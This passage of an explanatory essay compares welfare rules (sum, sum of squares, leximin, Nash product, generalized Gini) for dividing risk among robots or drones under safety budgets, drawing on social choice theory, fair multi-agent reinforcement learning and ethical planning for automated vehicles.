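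A planner could avoid that by first giving each robot the risk that its safest route requires, then dividing the rest evenly. If three robots share a budget of 6 and their safest routes need 3, 0 and 0, they get 4, 1 and 1. The mission can go ahead, but the first robot may still run four times as much risk as either of the others.

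## What does each rule for adding up members' interests do to the budgets?

Because 4-1-1 and 3-3-0 have the same team reward and the same Jain's index, choosing between them means weighing one drone's risk against another's. Economists and philosophers have developed several welfare functions for doing this, which are formulas that combine the members' separate gains and losses into one number for ranking outcomes. In this section, "burden" means a member's risk, measured as expected cost.

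### Limits and weights

A team reward with safety budgets falls short of a welfare function because the reward has no term for members' burdens. A member's risk counts for nothing until it reaches the budget, and beyond that no gain to the team can justify more. The Lagrangian does subtract each member's cost at some rate, but these rates, the multipliers, don't reflect how badly a crash would hurt a drone's owner.

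A sum of the members' welfare would include that harm. Suppose everyone agrees that one unit of risk to any drone cancels out 4 points of team reward. A flight by A is then worth 5 − 4 = 1, a flight by B −1 and a flight by C −3, so the best plan is 4-0-0, but the team with budgets still flies 4-2-0.

*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) maximizes a welfare function, the sum of the agents' rewards, while guaranteeing each agent a minimum reward. An agent's reward therefore still counts above the minimum, whereas a drone's risk matters only when it reaches the limit.

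### Earning 18 with the least burden

The rules are easiest to compare if the team's reward stays fixed. Suppose the drones must earn 18, as they did with two flights each, and the planner wants them to do it with the least burden. Each drone keeps its budget of 4. The numbers of flights a, b and c are averages over many shifts, so they can be fractions:

$$5a+3b+c=18.$$

"Least burden" can mean several things, and they lead to very different plans.

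| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least total risk | minimize a + b + c | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Least sum of squares | minimize a² + b² + c² | 2.57 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 4.63 |
| Largest product of unspent budgets | maximize (4 − a)(4 − b)(4 − c) | 2.6 | 1.67 | 0 | 4.27 |
| Least maximum | minimize the largest of a, b, c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

For the least total, A does all the flying because it earns the most per unit of risk, and 18/5 is 3.6.

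When the rule adds up squares, giving slightly more risk to a drone that already has x units raises the sum by about 2x per extra unit and earns v per extra unit. In the best plan, the ratio 2x/v is the same for every drone, because otherwise a small shift between two drones would lower the sum. The flights are therefore in the ratio 5:3:1. If they are 5k, 3k and k, then 25k + 9k + k = 18, so k is about 0.514.

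The product is easier to work out from the unspent budgets. Twelve flights would earn 36, so the unspent budgets, multiplied by 5, 3 and 1, must add up to 36 − 18 = 18. The product is largest when these three terms are equal, at 6 each, but C would then need 6 unspent units and has only 4. C therefore stays on the ground, and A and B split the remaining 14 equally, at 7 each. This leaves A with 7/5 = 1.4 units unspent and B with 7/3 = 2.33.

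For the least maximum, if no drone flies more than m times, the team earns at most 9m, so m has to be at least 2.

None of these plans uses up A's budget. A carries all the risk under the least-total rule, 61% under the product rule, 56% under the squares rule and a third under the least-maximum rule. But reducing A's risk adds more risk to the others than it takes off A. Going from 3.6-0-0 to 2-2-2 lowers A's risk by 1.6 units and adds 4 units to B and C combined.

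The rules' results differ less when only whole flights are allowed. For earnings of exactly 18, the total, squares and product rules would all give 3-1-0, and only the least-maximum rule would give 2-2-2.

### Four axioms

Economists compare such rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should arguably meet. Four of them separate the rules here:

- Pareto: a plan is better if it lowers someone's burden and raises nobody's.
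- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member bears which burden.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle, after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton: moving some burden from a member with more to a member with less is an improvement, provided that the total stays the same and the two don't change places.
- Separability: members whose burdens are the same under two plans have no effect on which plan is better.

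| Rule | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sum of squares | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum | no | yes | no | no |
| Leximin (maximum, with ties broken by the next largest) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Product of unspent budgets | if all have some left | if budgets are equal | if budgets are equal and all have some left | if all have some left |
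| Generalized Gini | yes | yes | yes | no |

The total fails the Pigou-Dalton principle because a transfer that narrows the gap between two members leaves the total unchanged. The maximum fails the Pareto axiom because it ranks 2-2-2 and 2-0-0 as equally good.

These axioms don't settle the main disagreement between the rules, which is how much extra total risk to accept for a more even division. The Pigou-Dalton principle ranks 2-2-2 above 4-2-0, since both have a total risk of 6. It can't rank 2-2-2 against 3.6-0-0, because replacing one of A's flights takes five of C's, which raises the total. Ranking by total risk allows no increase, leximin allows any amount, and the other rules fall in between.

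### The sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding up. It is a theorem with three premises, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out in modern form:

1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The planner does the same.
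3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

The planner therefore ranks plans by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, Σw_i u_i. By the third premise, the planner's value for a plan depends only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two plans, each member's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two plans. By the second premise, the planner's value for the coin toss is also halfway between its values for the two plans. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, has this property for every pair of plans.

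Adding the Pareto axiom makes all the weights positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who violates the Pareto principle only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum.

The theorem allows the weights to be unequal. Doubling A's utility scale and halving A's weight gives the same ranking, so, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out, equal weights mean nothing until the scales have a meaning. Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, is that someone with an equal chance of being any member would choose the plan with the highest average utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) instead considers options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. If the planner is indifferent between all such options, the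 difference in utility between worst and best has to count the same for each person. Both arguments assume an answer to whether one member's burden can be compared with another's.

The main objection to using a sum is that it can sacrifice one member to the rest, as the 3.6-0-0 division does to A. Utilitarians usually reply that they add up utilities, not units of risk. If each further wreck hurts an owner more than the last, maximizing total utility will spread the risk without a separate rule. For example, if the harm rose with the square of the risk, the division would be the same as under the sum of squares.

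This reply works for an owner who may have to pay for several wrecks, but not for a crash that can happen only once, such as one that kills a pilot. By Harsanyi's first premise, raising the chance of that crash from 3% to 4% is just as bad as raising it from 0% to 1%. So if the harm is equal for all members, the sum still gives all the risk to A.

Critics have also attacked the premises. Amartya Sen objected that numbers built from people's choices between gambles may not measure those people's well-being. Peter Diamond rejected the second premise because it gives no weight to the fairness of a lottery.

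### Priority to the worse off

Derek Parfit and Matthew Adler defend the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. As a formula, this is a sum of transformed welfare levels,

$$W=\sum_i g(u_i),$$

where g rises ever more slowly. For burdens, the counterpart is a sum of powers, Σx_i^p with p above 1, so that each further unit counts for more. The power sets the degree of priority. With p = 1.5 the drones' division is 2.94, 1.06 and 0.12, with p = 2 it is the sum-of-squares division, and with p = 3 it is 2.32, 1.79 and 1.04.

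Parfit compared the idea to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Similarly, a heavy burden deserves extra weight because it is heavy, regardless of what others bear, which is why the rule is separable.

Egalitarians object that comparisons between people matter too. A's owner may accept 2.57 units of risk but still resent that C's owner has only a fifth as much. Parfit replies with the levelling-down objection, which is that if the gap were bad in itself, sending C on pointless flights would improve things in one respect, even though it would help nobody. The objection has force, but a planner can't use it to choose a power. Without further argument, the choice between 2.94 and 2.32 for A is a matter of judgment.

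### The heaviest burden first

John Rawls argued in 1971 that people should judge a society's basic institutions by the prospects of its worst-off group. In his thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their place in society or the odds of having any particular place, so they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment but gave people equal odds of having each place, so they would maximize average welfare instead.

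The plain version of this rule, maximin, is based only on the position of the worst off. Sen suggested breaking ties by the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. This version, leximin, meets all four axioms. In the drone example, both versions result in 2-2-2.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) illustrates the usual objection to leximin with numbers. Leximin ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100. A similar case would arise with the drones if C earned only 0.01 per flight. Leximin would then send C on 2.247 flights so that A and B could make 2.247 each instead of 2.25. C would take on more than two units of risk to spare each of the others about 0.003. The sum-of-squares rule would give C only 0.005 flights.

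Rawls replied that the principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, because in a just society the prospects of different groups tend to rise together. That may be true of a society's institutions, but it is less helpful for a program that divides risk among drones, because the program has to apply its rule to whatever numbers it is given.

### The product of what is left

John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. In the drone example, each drone's gain is its unspent budget, so a drone that has used up its budget has a gain of zero.

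The strongest argument for the product is that it needs no common unit. Suppose a unit of risk hurts A's owner twice as much as it hurts the others. Under the sum, B would fly all four of its flights and A only 1.2. Under the product, the flights would not change, because doubling one factor doubles the product for every plan.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Nash product is the only rule, up to relabelling of its values, that meets their four axioms. The first three are Pareto, anonymity and a continuity condition. The fourth requires that only the ratios between a member's values under different policies matter. The generalized Gini rule fails only the fourth axiom, and anyone who thinks that A's greater harm should count has a reason to reject that axiom.

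The product also depends on where zero is set. If A's budget rises from 4 to 5, A's risk rises from 2.6 to 3.1 and B's falls from 1.67 to 0.83, even though A had not reached its old limit. An engineer who gives A a generous limit just in case therefore also gives A more risk. The change would not affect the results under the other three rules in the comparison.

A defender can answer that the zero point should be the most risk an owner would accept before leaving the team. A higher budget would then show that the owner is willing to take more risk, though not if an engineer set the budget for technical reasons.

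Mandal and Gan do prove one guarantee for the worst off. With n members, the product rule leaves each member at least 1/n of what that member would have under the maximin rule. For three drones, the guaranteed minimum is a third of 2 units, or about 0.67, and A keeps 1.4.

### Weights by rank

The generalized Gini rule, which John Weymark set out in 1981, sorts the members from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off:

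$$G_w(u)=\sum_k w_k\,u_k^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n.$$

The arrow means that the values are sorted in increasing order. For burdens, the largest weight goes to the heaviest burden. Each weight is tied to a rank rather than to a particular member, so the rule remains anonymous.

| Weights on largest, middle and smallest burden | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
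| 4, 2, 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small change in the weights can shift the division sharply. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a rule designed for fairness gives A the same share as the plain total does. B gets a share only when the largest weight is more than 5/3 of the second, because A earns 5 per flight and B earns 3.

Unlike the priority view, this rule considers how members' burdens compare with one another, which is why it isn't separable. Suppose the weights are 4 for the largest burden, 2 for the next and 1 for the smallest, with lower scores being better, and A and B can bear either 4 and 0 or 3 each. If C bears nothing, the uneven plan is better, because 4-0-0 scores 16 and 3-3-0 scores 18. If C bears 3, the even plan is better, because 4-0-3 scores 22 and 3-3-3 scores 21. To a prioritarian, C's burden is irrelevant to a choice that affects only A and B. An egalitarian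 can reply that it is relevant, because the options include an equal division only when C bears 3.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy that is best under this rule is also best under some fixed set of weights on the members. But other policies may be equally good under those weights. In the drone example, weights of 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C make 2.25-2.25-0 optimal, along with every other way for A and B to earn 18 between them.

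### Training with a welfare function

A learning program can maximize any of these functions in place of a team reward. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) does this for teams with SOTO, the method that treated the most patients in the hospital test. SOTO estimates how a change in behaviour would affect each user's reward, then gives more weight to the effects on users who are currently worse off. With the generalized Gini weights used in the experiments, each user counts half as much as the next worse-off user, so among ten users the worst off counts 512 times as much as the best off.

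An agent that trains on such a score from the start has trouble telling its own mistakes from its teammates'. SOTO therefore gives each agent two policies. The first learns to maximize the reward of the agent's own users. The second learns to maximize the welfare function and takes the first policy's output as an input. The agents begin with the first policy and switch entirely to the second by halfway through training.

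In one test, ten agents of different sizes collected items, and each item made an agent bigger and faster, so early luck compounded. With Gini weights, SOTO collected more than FEN, the earlier fairness method, both in total and for the worst-off agent. It also had the lowest waiting times in a simulated grid of nine traffic lights. The researchers could not use the family of rules that includes the Nash product in the traffic test, because waiting times were entered as negative rewards and the formulas require positive ones. The same problem arises with risk, so a planner has to convert it into something positive, such as unspent budget, which means choosing a zero point.

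Fairness between users sometimes reduces the total very little. When Weng trained a controller for a junction with eight lanes, the Gini rule divided the waiting much more evenly between lanes and raised the average wait by 1.5%, from 421 to 427 time steps.

The Nash product is harder to learn if it has to be high within each run. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected product, unless P = NP. Their proof turns a hard problem, sharing out indivisible goods, into a learning task in which the agent hands out one item per step. A program can efficiently find the policy with the best product of average rewards, but that policy may treat users unequally in every run. Fan and colleagues' algorithm tracks what each user has received so far and favours those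 who have fallen behind.

Mandal and Gan found that the reward lost while learning to maximize the product grows exponentially with the number of agents, which doesn't happen with the minimum or the Gini rule. Much of this growth comes from measuring the loss on the product's scale. If each of n values can be as high as H, their product can be as high as Hⁿ.

Designers don't have to commit to one rule before they see its results. The sum, the Nash product and the minimum are all cases of the generalized mean

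$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1 for the sum (as an average), p approaching 0 for the product and p approaching −∞ for the minimum. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. For a health programme with limited staff, they produced three policies, aiming for at least 60% of the best attainable score at every p. The staff could then compare what each policy did for people of different ages and levels of education. This is probably easier than debating the value of p, though someone still has to choose.

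### Cars that weigh other people's risk

Automated cars offer the most direct test, because what they divide is physical danger. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk of each path for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision times its expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk if it has an alternative. It then weighs three principles, along with comfort and progress:

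$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}.$$

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average gap between two road users' risks, and J_M depends on the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, keeps J_M from dominating. Another term gives less weight to the risk of people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

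The researchers compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The risk to others was much lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, though they still faced more risk than the car.

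The simulated accidents support this less clearly. The total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were few accidents. The other road users also didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Since they tested all the principles together, it isn't clear which protected the cyclists.

The equal weights have a side effect that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose two road users face risks of 3% and 1%. The average and the gap are both 2 points, so the two terms add up to 4. If the safer person's risk rises to 2%, the average rises to 2.5 and the gap falls to 1, for a total of 3.5. The lower total counts as an improvement, although one person is in more danger and nobody is safer. This is levelling down, and it violates the Pareto axiom. Together, the two terms amount to a generalized Gini rule with a negative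 weight on the safest person. To avoid levelling down for any number of road users, the weight on equality has to be less than half the weight on average risk.

A plain sum may be enough to protect others if it includes their risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticize the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A driver can't predict what a car in the blind spot will do, so the same manoeuvre may be riskier from that driver's point of view. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that minimized everyone's combined risk took 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for its own car than a selfish planner did, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only the others did worst overall, because it put its own car in considerable danger without consistently making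 the others much safer. As in the earlier study, the other road users didn't react. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain those road users were about the car.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) puts Geisslinger and colleagues' three principles inside a safety budget. The car learns to maximize a reward for progress and smooth driving, while a multiplier keeps the combined score for average risk, inequality and worst harm below a limit. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. The selfish version applies the same kind of limit to only the car's own risk.

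| Cost limit | Car's risk, selfish | Car's risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

Without any cost, the car's risk was 0.082 and the others' was 0.398, so even the selfish limit made everyone safer. The ethical version reduced the others' risk further at every limit. These gains are uncertain, because the risk to others varied between scenarios by about as much as its average. The limit also applies to a different quantity in each version, so the same limit may simply have been stricter for the ethical one.

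With this design, the welfare function affects behaviour only while the limit binds. Once the combined score is below the limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, leaving the car with no incentive to reduce the remaining risk or spread it more evenly.

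## Can one member's risk be compared with another's?

Every rule for dividing burdens assumes some comparison between members. Adding up the drones' risks treats a unit of risk for A as equal to a unit for B, and a rule that reduces the heaviest burden requires a planner to know whose is heaviest. In this section, "burden" can mean either a member's risk or the reward it gives up, because choosing between them is part of the problem.

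A planner could try to avoid such comparisons by asking each drone's owner only to rank the possible plans. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine such rankings into a team ranking while meeting a few conditions that look mild.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose each owner wants their own drone to fly as little as possible, and the team is considering three plans for its six slots.

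| Owner | First choice (A-B-C) | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's | 0-4-2 | 2-0-4 | 4-2-0 |
| B's | 2-0-4 | 4-2-0 | 0-4-2 |
| C's | 4-2-0 | 0-4-2 | 2-0-4 |

Two of the three owners prefer 0-4-2 to 2-0-4, two prefer 2-0-4 to 4-2-0, and two prefer 4-2-0 to 0-4-2. Majority voting therefore can't settle on a division, because each one loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

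Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem has five conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). For a rule that ranks joint policies, they are:

1. The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If every member strictly prefers one policy to another, the team ranking does too.
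4. No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the team ranking always follows.
5. The team's ranking of two policies depends only on how the members rank those two.

With two or more members and at least three policies, no rule meets all five.

### Why budgets don't avoid the problem

There are 28 ways to divide six flights among three drones, and individual budgets of 4 leave 19 of them. Arrow's theorem still applies to those 19, because its first condition concerns the variety of rankings and each owner can still rank the plans in any order. The 19 include all three plans in the circle above.

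The theorem applies unless the budgets leave fewer than three plans. Budgets of 2, for example, leave only the plan 2-2-2, but then whoever set the budgets has already chosen the division.

Narrowing the range of possible rankings is more promising. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along one line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite, in either direction. Owners who disagree only about the size of a pooled budget may well have such preferences. If three such owners want 3, 6 and 9 units, a budget of 6 wins against any other. Voting on how to divide the budget is harder, because the possible divisions among three drones don't lie along one line.

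If the planner knows that all the owners care only about their own drone's flights, it has just one set of rankings to deal with. A rule that favours the plan whose busiest drone makes the fewest flights would then meet the other four conditions. But this rule assumes that a flight is equally bad for every owner, which is the kind of comparison the planner wanted to avoid. And if some owners also care about the team's earnings or about one another's risk, the planner can no longer predict their rankings. Self-interest doesn't generally remove the problem either. In *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, d'Aspremont (1985) cites versions of Arrow's theorem for the narrower ranges of preferences that economists usually assume.

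### Sen's reply

Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that Arrow's planner has too little information. Sen's framework assigns each member a number for each plan, measuring how well off that member would be under it.

Numerical scores don't help if they are meaningful only within one member's own scale. Suppose A's owner scores two plans at 1 and 2. If the scale has no fixed unit or zero, scores of 10 and 500 contain the same information. We could tell how strongly the owner prefers one plan to the other only by comparing them with a third, which Arrow's fifth condition rules out.

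What does help is being able to compare numbers between members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison:

- Levels: is A worse off under this plan than B is?
- Units: does A gain more from a change than B loses?
- Zeros: is a member above or below some fixed point?

Any one of them is enough to avoid Arrow's result. A safety budget could supply the zero, with members above it if they are within their limits and below it if they are not. The encyclopedia's example of a rule that needs only zeros is a head count. Here, it would favour the plan with the fewest members over their limits, and one chosen member would break ties. But if every available plan respects every budget, all the plans tie and that one member decides everything. A limit can therefore rule out unacceptable plans, but it doesn't help the planner choose among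 the acceptable ones.

### What each rule needs to compare

The rules for dividing burdens differ in the comparisons they need.

| Rule | Levels | Units | Fixed zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | no | yes | no |
| Leximin | yes | no | no |
| Generalized Gini | yes | yes | no |
| Sum of squares | yes | yes | yes |
| Product of unspent budgets | no | no | yes, for each member |

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that the comparisons a planner can make in turn largely determine the rule.

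Suppose the planner can compare units of burden between members but not levels. The anonymity axiom makes burdens of 1 for A and 0 for B as good as 0 for A and 1 for B. Since A's level can't be compared with B's, adding 10 to A's burden in both cases doesn't change the ranking, so 11 and 0 must be as good as 10 and 1. Moving a unit of burden from one member to another therefore never matters, however much the first already bears. Only the total counts, and by the Pareto axiom a lower total is better.

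Suppose that the planner can compare levels but not units, and prefers burdens of 3 and 2 to burdens of 4 and 1. Only the order of the figures has meaning, so replacing 2 with 3.98 and 3 with 3.99 changes nothing. The planner must therefore also prefer 3.99 and 3.98 to 4 and 1, although this spares one member 0.01 and adds 2.98 to the other's burden. If only levels can be compared, the Pareto, anonymity and separability axioms leave only leximin and its mirror image, which always favours the best-off member. A weak equity condition, that the best-off member's interests must not always prevail, excludes the mirror image.

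The total also meets that equity condition and the other three axioms. d'Aspremont draws the "disturbing conclusion" that the difference between the total and leximin can come entirely from which comparisons the planner can make. A planner who can compare only levels gives absolute priority to the worst off because of a lack of information, not for any moral reason.

Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that planners who can compare both levels and units can use many more rules, including any weighted blend of the average and the position of the worst off. Adding the separability axiom leaves only leximin and rules that rank options by the total, except perhaps in ties. If very small changes in burdens must also never reverse a clear ranking, only the total remains.

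### Does the Nash product avoid comparisons?

The Nash product seems to need no comparison between members, because it works without a common unit. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived it as a rule for whole societies, measuring each person's gain relative to a state that is among the worst for everyone.

That zero must stay fixed, because d'Aspremont proves that Arrow's impossibility result applies again if each member has a separate unit and the planner may shift everyone's zero by the same amount. The product of the drones' unspent budgets is therefore only as well founded as the limits from which the planner measures them.

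Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under the product rule a barely noticeable change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. If A has only 0.01 units of its budget left, giving it another 0.01 doubles the product, and so does raising B's unspent budget from 2 units to 4. The rule therefore counts a doubling for A as equal to a doubling for B, and that exchange rate also needs a justification.

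All these results also assume that only the members' figures matter, not what produced them. Sen objected with two cases. In one, a tax takes from a rich person and gives to a poor one. In the other, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch, to the delight of a miserable pedestrian. The gains and losses may be identical, but few people would judge the two cases alike. Similarly, a planner who looks only at risk totals can't distinguish a risk that A accepts by taking a shortcut from an equal risk that B's wake imposes on A.

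### Three units out of 4, or five out of 20

For example, a team might have two drones, a small courier with a budget of 4 units and a large cargo drone with a budget of 20. The courier has used 3 units and the cargo drone 5. Both have made detours to keep their routes apart, losing the courier 2 of a possible 5 points and the cargo drone 6 of a possible 60.

| Measure of burden | Courier | Cargo drone | Who bears more? |
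| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 3 | 5 | Cargo drone |
| Share of own budget used | 75% | 25% | Courier |
| Reward given up | 2 | 6 | Cargo drone |
| Share of possible reward given up | 40% | 10% | Courier |

Which drone gets the next unit of risk depends on how the planner measures burden. A planner who wants to protect the worse-off drone would give that unit to the courier if burden means the amount of risk a drone carries, and to the cargo drone if it means the share of its risk budget used.

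Adding up burdens doesn't avoid the problem either. Measured in raw units, one more unit of risk adds the same amount to the total whichever drone takes it. Measured as a share of each drone's budget, it adds 25 percentage points if the courier takes it and 5 if the cargo drone does. The planner then gives the courier's risk five times the weight, only because the courier's budget is 4 units and the cargo drone's is 20.

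Suppose someone cuts the cargo drone's budget from 20 to 6. It has used 83% of the new budget, so it becomes the worse-off drone by that measure, although neither drone runs more risk than before. Whoever sets the budgets has therefore already compared the members, perhaps without meaning to.

The share of budget used is a reasonable measure of burden if the cargo drone's owner is well insured and has agreed to take five times as much risk. But if an engineer chose a limit of 20 because training went more smoothly with a looser limit, the share has little to do with how much a crash would hurt anyone.

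Raw cost depends on someone's judgment of how many units each kind of event is worth. With Lei and colleagues' weights, a robot that touches a wall at one sensor point has the same cost as one that pushes the wrong way five times. These weights may be a good choice for training, but they don't measure harm.

### Finding a common measure

One way to put people on the same scale is to set each person's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. The share of a safety budget used works similarly, with the limit as the worst acceptable outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard objection: someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off, even though the second person costs far more to satisfy. With safety budgets, an anxious owner might insist on a small limit, while an owner who has grown used to danger accepts a large one.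 A planner who equalized the shares would then assign most of the risk to the owner who is used to danger.

Another proposal is to count the steps a person can distinguish between outcomes. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1957 that a voter who distinguishes 99 steps between two candidates would then outweigh one who sees only "for" and "against", although the second may feel just as strongly. An owner who divides risks only into acceptable and unacceptable would likewise carry less weight than one who draws finer distinctions.

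Instead of using numbers, each owner could grade every plan as "safe", "tolerable" or "dangerous", and the team could rank plans by their middle grade. With an odd number of owners, at least three, this method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But it works only if the owners share a standard, so that "tolerable" means roughly the same to all of them.

A planner can also compare things that other people can check, such as the chance of injury or the money lost. John Rawls did this for whole societies. He compared people by their rights, opportunities and income, using an index that is the same for everyone because they agree to it, not because they would all get the same satisfaction from it. This approach is convincing for bodily harm, because a 1% chance of a broken leg is serious for anyone, and a planner can count it equally without a theory of happiness. It works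 less well for wrecks, since the same repair bill might bankrupt one owner and hardly affect another. The planner could then compare each loss with the owner's income, which is still a choice, though the owners can see and dispute it.

### Whose burden is it?

Engineers assign the cost figures to drones, but people bear the harm. The owner pays for a wrecked drone, users don't receive their parcels, and a crash can injure bystanders. If a machine's own losses matter morally, it is another party to compare, but the cost figure an engineer assigned to it isn't evidence that its losses matter.

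The number of people who have a stake in each drone can vary. Suppose one company owns drones A and B, and somebody else owns drone C. A and B fly over the same street, while C flies over empty fields.

| Flights (A-B-C) | Team reward | Risk to the company | Risk to C's owner | Risk from flights over the street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-2-2 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2-1-3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
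| 2-0-4 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3-3-0 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4-1-1 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The 2-2-2 division is equal between drones but gives the company twice as much risk as C's owner. Dividing risk equally between the owners requires giving the drones unequal work, as in 2-1-3. The people in the street would be safer still under 2-0-4, where C makes most of the flights and could fall only on empty fields. The last two plans tie on team reward and Jain's index, but when the people are included, 4-1-1 is safer for those in the street and divides risk more evenly between the owners.

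Dividing risk equally among machines also makes an owner's share depend on how many machines it uses. If the company replaces A with two smaller drones, dividing six flights equally among the four drones gives the company 4.5 flights and C's owner 1.5. The anonymity axiom is hard to reject when the members are people, but it is much less plausible when they are machines that represent different numbers of people.

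Protecting one group can also harm another. Moving flights from A to C reduces the risk to A's owner and to the people under the route, but the team delivers less, which harms its users. To account for both the users and the people under the route, a planner has to count lost reward as well as risk.

Zimmer and colleagues address part of this problem by defining fairness over users instead of agents. A user can be one person or a group, and an agent can serve any number of users. The usual comparison between agents is then a special case in which each agent has exactly one user.

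Their traffic test still falls into that special case, because each of the nine agents controls one junction and its score is the total waiting time there. Ten drivers who wait a minute each count the same as one driver who waits ten minutes. Their method also assumes that each user's reward depends on only one agent, and they leave users who depend on several to future work. The method therefore doesn't cover a driver who crosses four junctions, or someone who lives under the routes of both A and B.

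Treating people as groups can also obscure the risk to individuals. Kim and colleagues allow a stakeholder to be a section of the population, or even an abstract value. In their health example, one reward might favour older people and another might favour people on low incomes. Someone who is both old and poor then counts twice, and someone who is neither may not count at all. To compare the risks to people under the drones' routes, a planner would have to list the residents and add up the risk each one faces from every drone.

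## Is a personal limit a right, or only a ceiling?

In the plan 4-2-0, drone A uses its whole risk budget of 4 units, while B has 2 units left and C has 4. A's owner could complain that the others had room to take some of the risk, and the team could reply that A never went over its limit. Whether that is a good reply depends on what the limit is for. In this section, "burden" means the risk a member runs.

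### Three readings of a budget of 4

The limit might be a right, held by A's owner or by the people under A's route. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints", which rule out certain ways of pursuing a goal no matter how much good the goal would do. He contrasted this with treating respect for rights as a goal, which might lead someone to violate one person's right to prevent five other violations. The constrained Markov game has a similar form, because the team maximizes its reward only over joint policies that meet every limit.

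If the limit is a right, no extra reward justifies a fifth flight by A without the right-holder's consent. But 4-2-0 violates nobody's right. A's owner has no complaint about the unused risk in the other budgets, because a right to face no more than 4 units of risk doesn't guarantee facing no more risk than others do.

The limit might instead mark the point up to which a risk is acceptable. This is the sufficiency view, which Harry Frankfurt defended in 1987 for money. He argued that morality requires everyone to have enough, and that once they do, it doesn't matter if some have more. On this view, drone A's burden of 4 and drone C's burden of 0 are both acceptable, and the gap between them doesn't matter.

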